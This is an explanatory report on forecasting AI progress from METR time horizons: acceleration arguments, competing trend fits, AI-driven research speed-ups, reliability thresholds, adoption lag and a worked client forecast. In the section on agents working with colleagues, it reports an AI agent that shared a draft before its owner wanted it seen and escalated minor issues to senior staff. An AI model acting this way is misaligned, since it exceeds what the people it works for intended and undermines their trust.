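Another argument for acceleration comes from the definition of the horizon, the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do any task a person can. If it succeeded more than half the time at every length, it would have no finite horizon. Growth with a fixed doubling time never makes a finite horizon infinite, so the curve would have to steepen first. METR calls this a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential in its January note on the limitations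 of time horizons.

A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon could pass 10, 100 and 1,000 years and still be finite. The respondent agreed that exponentials are much more common in general, but defended a superexponential for this trend. Neither argument indicates when the curve would bend upward from an exponential. METR adds that horizons of several years are poorly defined. None of its tasks involve back-and-forth with a person, so a "three-year horizon" could mean working alone for three years or working with regular feedback from a manager.

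The third argument is that AI may speed up AI research. This would accelerate ability itself, not just the horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a standard equation from the economics of growth, which can be written as:

growth rate of *S* = *R* × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is software efficiency, meaning how much developers get out of a given amount of computing power (compute), and *R* is research effort. The exponent *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If better software also does some of the research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *S*^*λ*, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the work. When *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.15, each doubling of *S* takes about 10% less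 time than the one before.

### Adding up shorter and shorter doublings

If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take:

*d* × (1 − *r*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

With a first doubling of 3.6 months and *r* = 0.9, the doublings take 3.6, 3.24, 2.92, 2.62 months and so on. As the number of doublings *n* grows, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon three years after the first doubling begins.

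The next table starts from METR's November 2026 figures (a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months) and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Target | Fixed doubling time | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter | Each 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9.5 months | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| One working year | 22.4 months | 19.6 | 17.3 | 13.5 |
| Ten working years | 34.3 months | 27.9 | 22.8 | 15.9 |
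| 125 working years | 47.4 months | 35.4 | 27.0 | 17.1 |
| Infinite horizon | Never | 72 | 36 | 18 |

For a working month, a 10% acceleration brings the date forward by less than a month, far less than the error in the starting level. For 125 years, it brings the date forward by 20 months. The last row follows from the formula but is not a prediction, because something the formula leaves out, such as the time it takes to train a model, would slow the doublings before they took only days or hours.

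New data will take a while to distinguish these curves. After 12 months, the horizon on the 10% curve would be 1.4 times as long as on the fixed one, a difference too small to detect reliably given METR's usual margin of error. The ratio would reach three after 18 months and about 14 after two years.

### Four trends through the same results

Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested how well METR's existing results determine the shape of the curve. It replaced METR's two-stage fit with a single model from educational testing, where a student's percentage score similarly depends on which questions were in the exam. The model gives each AI an ability, and each task a difficulty and a slope, much as the ECI does for benchmarks. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time humans take, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty,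 whereas METR's standard fit treats them as equally hard.

Moss then let ability follow one of four trends over time:

- a linear trend, which gives a fixed doubling time and has two parameters
- a quadratic trend, which accelerates and has three
- a power law, which has three and can bend either way
- a saturating trend, which has four and levels off at a ceiling

All four fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, which Moss considers too little to choose between them. Their dates for a 50% horizon differed much more. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

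| Trend | One month | Range | 125 years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

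The linear trend had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. All these ranges are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats METR's human completion times as exact. Each range also assumes that its own curve is correct. The linear and quadratic curves reach 125 years 31 months apart, a gap wider than the linear trend's range for that date.

The data cannot show which curve is right because the curves differ mainly at future dates, for which there are no models yet. In the existing data, a slight upward bend looks much like a straight line with some scatter. The newest models would show a bend most clearly, but their horizons are the least certain. In Bayesian terms, when two curves predict the data equally well, the odds between them stay roughly at the prior, which is what the forecaster believed beforehand. "Your priors rule here," Moss writes. Someone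 who gives the linear and quadratic trends equal weight gets an average date of about March 2031 for a 125-year horizon. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from one trend to the other shifts that average by three months.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

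A METR researcher suggested in the comments that the older models, going back to GPT-2, would count against the more strongly curved trends. Moss added them, and the scores then differed by only about three points. But the older results introduced a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that a trend with a break when reasoning models arrived predicted later results slightly better than a steadily accelerating one.

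Requiring 80% success makes every date later, but how much later depends on how 80% success is defined. Moss distinguishes a typical task, of average difficulty for its length, from a task picked at random, which may be much harder. The horizon for random tasks was about ten times shorter. Using that shorter horizon moved the 125-year date from December 2032 to August 2034 on the linear trend, and from February to December 2030 on the quadratic one. The choice of curve therefore moves the date more than the choice of definition. METR's staff doubted that the gap between typical and random tasks is so large. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's own estimate was 42.

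### A parameter worth 22 years

The AI Futures Project builds acceleration into its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the project's model, which simulates progress towards milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. One of the model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, much like *r* in the formula above. METR pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and that little data exists to set it.

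METR's simpler model has eight parameters and assumes no superexponential growth in horizons. It also assumes that AI never automates all of research. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), so automating half the tasks doubles the pace and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. The median simulation reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032. An early date therefore doesn't require superexponential growth in horizons, although the model's inputs are, in its author's words, "basically educated guesses".

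The AI Futures Project came to share some of METR's doubts. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend is, and that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The group's record is not clear evidence for acceleration either. *AI 2027* described research that speeds itself up. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they put it nearer 75%.

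### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

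METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold rise in the slope of Anthropic's version of the ECI. The rise was 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

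METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic said it redacted evidence to keep useful information from competitors. The redactions matter most for inferring that AI caused the speedup. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain uncertain how to combine it.

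Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If software used to supply half of the growth and compute growth stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
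2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software.
3. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a software speed-up of two to three times, which needs four to nine times the labour.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the requirement today to perhaps ten times.

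Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. This only weakly confirms it, since people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and different weights in the second step would change the answer a lot.

### The November revision

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

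They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given a speed-up of at least that size by November a chance of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's. To see where the new pace led, they set several methods side by side:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
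| Exponential through self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's own data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming self-sustaining acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates, and the last uses METR's result directly. The last method also gives the earliest and least reliable date. It keeps only the simulations that match an outcome to which the model gave a very low probability, so the forecast comes from the model's extreme tail, just after the model has made a poor prediction. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date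 moved later. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

The size of the surprise also depends on METR's central figure. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the 1.4-fold rise across all developers, and 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If the true figure is at the low end, the older forecasts need far less revision.

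### A faster pace or a continuing acceleration?

METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio between the slopes of two straight lines. It is evidence that Anthropic moved to a faster pace, which a forecaster can represent with a shorter fixed doubling time. A forecaster who uses an accelerating curve is also claiming that the pace will keep rising.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, offered an explanation in November 2026 that needs no feedback from AI to research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps the same training method simply reached Anthropic later. The industry would then have had one doubling of its pace, not two, and could not expect another without a new method of similar importance.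 This fits the smaller rise across all developers and METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration. It conflicts with METR's guess that AI is responsible for most of it now, and the reasons for that guess are redacted.

A single large improvement could also account for part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data matched quite well with a jump at Claude Mythos, a new and more capable family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. A jump alone did not match well. According to Mowshowitz, the case for a jump without a change of pace fails once unreleased models are included.

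Compute for experiments may limit how far AI can accelerate research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's data for November 2026, in which researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If progress comes from experiments, much of the extra AI work added little. But the researchers may have run larger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would not show.

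Naam's comparison is another reason for caution. The 80%-success task horizon that OpenAI measures in its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), whose toy model appears in the table, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling of pace rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, which say that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too, but it does not rule out a compute shortage later on. "Still could go either way," Davidson concludes. Forethought, a research organisation, had earlier estimated a chance of about 60% that software progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research.

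Diminishing returns could end the acceleration even without a shortage of compute. In Cotra's account, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on the relative sizes of *λ* and *β* in the growth equation above, and a year of faster progress at one company is not enough to measure either.

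### When to give a client an accelerating curve

A forecaster can leave out the accelerating curve for a target fewer than about three doublings away, because it would move the date by only a few weeks. The forecast should include one for a target six or more doublings away, such as a working year, especially if the client would lose more by preparing too late than too early. Any forecast of AI research itself should also include one, because the feedback would act there first.

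A forecast that uses an accelerating curve should also show a fixed doubling time as the reference case. METR's results support both about equally, and the assessment of Anthropic is a reason to take acceleration more seriously but doesn't show how strong it will be. Someone who believes only that Anthropic moved to a faster pace should use a shorter doubling time and keep it fixed.

The curve's label should state the assumption in words the client can question, such as "Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because AI speeds up AI research". "Superexponential forecast" is worse because it suggests that the data produced the curve. The forecaster should say that the 10% is a judgement, show the date for at least one other value, such as 5%, and stop the curve well before it becomes infinite. The forecaster should also present any probability attached to the curve as their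 own, since it comes from a prior and not from the fit.

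## From a capability threshold to an event in the client's work

METR's longest measured time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, a little more than three working days. At that length, AI has even odds of success on a self-contained task with a checkable answer. This doesn't mean that AI now does three days of a client's work at a time, because most clients need better odds and have messier tasks, and their staff also have to start using the agents. Each of these differences makes the change in the client's work come later than the date that the curve gives.

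### What a higher success rate costs

The success curve that METR fits to each model gives a horizon for any success rate, not only 50%. On that curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. Setting the odds equal to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) and solving for *t* gives the formula that METR uses:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

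At 80% the bracket is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or 1.2 hours. The model therefore has even odds of completing a task that takes a day and a half of work, but is 80% reliable only on tasks that take a little over an hour.

The number of doublings between the two horizons is 2 ÷ *β*, whatever the value of *h*. The table gives this number for Opus 4.6 and the equivalent time at the November pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

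| Success rate | Horizon | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | – |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3.3 | 12 months |
| 90% | 19 minutes | 5.3 | 19 months |
| 98% | 1 minute | 9.4 | 34 months |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 11.0 | 40 months |

At January's slower pace of 131 days, the step from 50% to 80% would take 14 months. The last two rows show only what the formula gives when extrapolated far beyond the data.

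These waits assume that the slope stays the same, but it may not. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, two doublings below its 50% horizon. The gap was about 2.9 doublings for Opus 4.5 and 3.3 for Opus 4.6. If the gap is really growing, the 80% horizon is rising more slowly than the 50% horizon, and using the 50% doubling time to forecast an 80% target will give a date that is too early.

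Part of the growth in the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from the fitting method. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, leaving a gap of only about 2.1 doublings. METR notes that both horizons come from one curve, so a model that improves on long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon because the extra successes flatten the curve.

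A client can't count on closing the gap by running the agent again. An agent that fails a ticket because it lacks some skill or piece of information will probably fail the next attempts for the same reason. Three tries at 50% each would therefore probably give less than the 88% chance of at least one success that they would give if attempts were independent. Someone would also have to work out which attempt had succeeded.

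### The dispute over 80% horizons

A client who assigns tickets as they arrive wants to know the success rate on a random ticket of a given length. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argued that METR's 80% time horizons are too long for this purpose, because at high success rates the hard tasks of a given length lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. For Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon is 5 minutes and METR's is 42, a gap of three doublings, or 11 months.

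METR's staff agreed that the random task is the right standard, but said their method already comes close to it. When they fit the curve near one hour, they include every attempt at every task of about that length, easy or hard. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a typical task, but doubted that it describes a random one.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ because many of the human completion times are guesses. Moss's model treats a bad guess as a real difference in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are and shortens the 80% horizon. The statistician handled the guessed times separately.

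This explanation is plausible and suggests that Moss's figure is too low. It doesn't show that METR's figure is right, so the reliability step needs its own range.

### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

Some work is worth automating only if the agent almost never fails. METR says that current task sets cannot be used to measure a 99% horizon, and estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Its January suite had 228 tasks across all lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three of 300 tasks. With 30 tasks, it would have a 74% chance of failing none, and its results would then look the same as those of an agent that never fails.

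The tasks also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, no model can score above 98%, so the estimated 99% horizon is zero for every model. Diversity matters too, because a narrow set of tasks could leave out the kind that would cause a failure in real use.

For work that must be highly reliable, a forecaster has no measured level to extrapolate from. The client's error records are a better source, because a firm that processes thousands of similar items can count failures too rare to appear in a benchmark.

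### Other kinds of work

METR's curve covers mostly software, and time horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, although the data for many of them were less robust. Horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software. For visual computer use, in which an agent reads a screen and operates it, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. METR also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes on the physical task of making coffee.

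A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take 19 to 24 months at 3.6 months each. That calculation assumes visual skills improve as fast as software skills. The ratio was measured on 2025 models, so a client whose staff spend the day in graphical programs needs a newer measurement of it.

Some differences are just as large within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If both kinds of task took people equally long, that difference would equal nearly six doublings at a slope of 0.6. The agents' success depended on the kind of task as well as its length.

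For some kinds of work, task length may not predict success at all. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track hours of work, and one of the time-horizon paper's main authors says the result is still unexplained. A time horizon is useful only if success falls as tasks get longer. A client can check this by sorting a few dozen past jobs by length and seeing whether agents fail the long ones more often.

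### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning has favoured work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. For example, it may take a year to see whether a research direction was a good one, and experts may still disagree.

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests (METR, 2026). But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

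In a later evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. This finding and the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff rejected in November both suggest that models had kept improving at verifiable work without improving as much at work that needs judgement.

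Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this a "growing chasm". They had agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the gap is growing, a forecaster can't correct for it with a fixed number of doublings, because the curves for the two kinds of work differ in slope as well as level.

No public series of horizons covers judgement-heavy work, so any date for it taken from METR's curve is little more than a guess. The forecaster can instead split the job into tasks. A consultant's week might include building a spreadsheet model, which a colleague can check against known figures, and deciding what to recommend, which nobody can check for months. The curve gives some evidence about when AI could build the spreadsheet. For the recommendation, the client would learn more by giving each new frontier model the same few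 cases and having senior staff score the answers without knowing who wrote them.

### Colleagues, hidden requirements and checking

METR's tasks are self-contained and require no knowledge of a particular codebase. Real software tasks involve unwritten style rules, undocumented decisions, and other people's unfinished work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a software benchmark. Their reasons included poor code quality and violations of project conventions.

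A forecaster can convert this gap into doublings. If maintainers reject half of all passing changes, an agent that passes a task 50% of the time gets its work accepted 25% of the time. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that drop is equivalent to shortening the horizon by a factor of 3^(1/0.6), or 6.2, which is 2.6 doublings. The conversion assumes that models learn to meet the hidden requirements as they improve at everything else. If maintainers kept rejecting half of all passing changes, the acceptance rate could never rise above 50%, so there would be no date at which it reached 80%.

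OpenAI's internal data give a larger correction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports November figures showing that agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers delegated to them. These statements are compatible because the first describes the longest tasks an agent can do, while the second describes how often agents succeed at ordinary tasks, which is closer to what a client will experience.

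With a slope of 0.6, a 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Naam's ratios imply nearly the same 80% horizon, 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's implied 50% horizon, or 3.6 doublings longer.

Naam's own factor of 33 is larger, probably in part because Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's measurements. Naam also lists impossible tasks as one objection to the comparison. If researchers sometimes delegate work that nobody could finish, the success rate falls at every task length, and the 80% horizon shortens the most.

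Good specifications can shrink the gap. Cotra points to agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than you would expect from the agents' measured horizons. The required behavior of a C compiler is unusually well documented. Few firms specify the work in their tickets that well, although they could write better tickets.

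Agents also have trouble working with colleagues. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a Google study that put an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but it also posted a link to a draft before the draft's owner wanted anyone to see it, and contacted senior people about minor problems. According to Mollick, an agent that needs something tends to go back to whoever started the task instead of finding the right person to ask. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so they don't test how well agents work with colleagues.

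Checking takes time too. Suppose that reviewing an agent's work takes a share *c* of the time the ticket would take a person, and that someone has to redo every failed ticket from scratch. The human time left is:

*c* + (1 − *p*)

If review takes 20% of the work of doing a task by hand, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time leaves 40% of the work. An agent that succeeds half the time leaves 70%, which is still a saving. A firm that asks for 80% may therefore be requiring a higher success rate than it needs, and lowering the threshold to 50% brings the forecast date forward by about a year. But the formula assumes reviewers catch every failure. If a missed failure is expensive, 80% may be too low.

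Human work does not fall in proportion as horizons lengthen. METR expects an agent that needs help half as often to fail in more complicated ways, so that helping it takes longer each time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gives a first measurement. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and Opus 4.6 was already unusually good at optimisation, which may have left less room for improvement. Even so, the measured speed-up is a better guide to how much faster a team would work with a newer model than a ratio of horizons is.

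### From capability to routine use

An agent that can do a job doesn't affect a firm's work until the firm uses it. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that businesses are spending billions of dollars on access to AI tools, but executives say most haven't worked out what to do next. The executives Mollick speaks to say that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the rest of the company struggles to coordinate with them. Those multiples are impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that individuals adopt AI much faster than organisations do.

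Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use its models. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often required reorganising roles and workplaces. Because these companies are already Anthropic's customers, firms in general are probably slower to change. The findings also affect how a client should define the event, because a forecast of "when AI replaces this team" could look wrong for years while the firm leaves vacancies unfilled.

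Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and want to study how to make testing faster.

People who expect fast uptake reply that capable enough AI will get around these obstacles, and the best evidence for their view comes from AI companies. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI says agents do three days of work for each day its researchers do. Davidson points out that a shortage of compute has not yet stopped research from speeding up.

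This evidence shows that uptake can be fast under ideal conditions. OpenAI's researchers build the tools they use, and according to Udinmwen some spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Davidson's argument is about compute and doesn't cover managers or regulators. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its agent use, because research has many other potential bottlenecks and people there still choose the priorities and judge the results. An insurer or a city council should assume a longer lag than an AI company would.

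None of these accounts gives the lag in months. The best substitute is the client's own history, measured as the time between the firm buying its last major software tool and most of the relevant staff using it every week. Legal review, security approval and retraining each leave dated records. The process might have taken three months at a small software company and two years at a bank.

### A worked case: three-day software tickets

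A firm asks when agents will be able to handle its three-day software tickets (24 working hours) at 80% success. The forecast starts on 20 November 2026, the date of METR's update, from a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. That horizon is for 50% success on METR's tasks, and at that success rate it already exceeds the 24-hour target.

The table turns each remaining difference into a delay in months. A negative figure means that models passed the level before the start date.

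| Step | Low | Central | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 24 hours at 50% on METR's tasks | −4.9 | −0.6 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Raise success from 50% to 80% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 6.8 |
| Move from METR's mix of tasks to software tickets | 0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Move from benchmark tasks to the firm's own tickets | 0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Put the agents into routine use | 3 | 9 | 18 | 15.0 |

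The inputs are:

- **Starting level.** The range is the factor of 2.3 in either direction that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human completion times.
- **Reliability.** The central figure uses a slope of 0.6. The low one uses the gap of 2.1 doublings that remained after METR removed the failures on short tasks, and the high one assumes that the slope falls further, to 0.5.
- **Task mix.** Few tickets resemble the machine-learning research tasks that Opus 4.6 did so well on. Leaving out the public tasks, which include them, cut its horizon by 40%, or about 0.7 of a doubling, so the range runs from zero to that.
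- **The firm's own tickets.** The central figure is the 2.6 doublings implied by the maintainers' rejections. The high one is Naam's factor of 33, and the low one assumes tickets as well specified as Cotra's examples. OpenAI's 3.6 doublings fall between the central and high figures, which seems right, since research is more open-ended than most tickets.
- **Routine use.** These figures are assumptions for a medium-sized firm and do not depend on the doubling time.

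With the central delays, the agents become good enough after 22 months, in September 2028, and the firm routinely uses them after 31 months, in June 2029. Adding all the low figures gives May 2027, and adding all the high ones gives August 2031. The client should get a narrower range than that, because errors are unlikely to fall on the same side at every step.

The move from benchmark tasks to the firm's own tickets contributes most to the spread, followed by adoption. Applying the percentage uncertainty in METR's January doubling time to the first four steps would give the date a range of about nine months. The doubling time, which forecasters argue about a great deal, matters half as much here as whether the tickets resemble the benchmark. If the tickets also required an agent to work through a graphical interface, the gap METR measured in 2025 would add another 19 to 24 months.

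The firm can measure the largest source of uncertainty itself. It could take 50 three-day tickets that its engineers have already closed, give an agent the code as it stood before each fix, and ask the engineers whether they would accept the result. That trial replaces the first four rows of the table, because it measures success on the firm's own work directly. The wait then follows from the odds:

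doublings needed = log₂(target odds ÷ current odds) ÷ *β*

Suppose the engineers accept 15 of the 50, a success rate of 30%. The current odds are then 0.43, and the target odds of 4 are 9.3 times as high. With a slope of 0.6, reaching the target takes 5.4 doublings, or 19 months. Allowing for the small sample gives a range of roughly 14 to 24 months. The slope still comes from METR's tasks, and values of 0.5 and 0.95 would give 23 and 12 months. If the firm includes some one-day and one-week tickets in the trial, it can also estimate the slope for its own work.

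## How wide the range should be: past errors and combined fits

For models released since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. At those rates, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 would grow to between 25 and 55 hours by 20 November 2026. On that day Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, just above the low end of the range.

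The interval leaves out uncertainty about the straight line, the 2023 starting date and the current level. The date forecast for a client depends on all three, so the interval is too narrow. A forecaster can estimate how much wider it should be by checking how far off similar forecasts have been.

### Backtesting the three windows

A backtest fits a curve to data up to a past date and compares the forecast with what came later. METR's January growth rates, fitted to three different periods, allow a simple backtest. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, a year of growth would give about 19 hours at the pace since 2019, 37 hours at the pace since 2023 and 93 hours at the pace since 2024.

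The correct date for the result is the day the best model came out, not the day METR published its score. METR's evaluations take time, so the model was public before 20 November. The table shows the forecasts for 20 November and for two months earlier, with errors in doublings. The measured value is 27 hours in both cases.

| Window starts | Forecast for 20 November | Error | Forecast for 20 September | Error |
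|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 hours | 0.5 too low | 15 hours | 0.8 too low |
| 2023 | 36 hours | 0.4 too high | 26 hours | Under 0.1 |
| 2024 | 90 hours | 1.7 too high | 56 hours | 1.0 too high |

The 2023 window looks best and the 2024 window worst, but the starting level and the result come from different task suites. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. METR's trend also suggests that the two scales differ. Extrapolating back from 27 hours on 20 November with its 110-day doubling time gives 2.8 hours for the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, about half the 5.3 hours METR had measured. The gap may be because Opus 4.5 was above the trend or because the new tasks give shorter horizons.

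If the new tasks account for the whole difference, 27 hours corresponds to about 52 hours on the old scale. That is 0.5 doublings above the forecast from the 2023 window and 0.8 below the one from 2024, so the two windows would have similar errors. The backtest therefore cannot show which window is best. But the result fell within the range of the three central forecasts whether it is taken as 27 or 52 hours, and the choice of window changed the forecast much more than the printed interval suggested.

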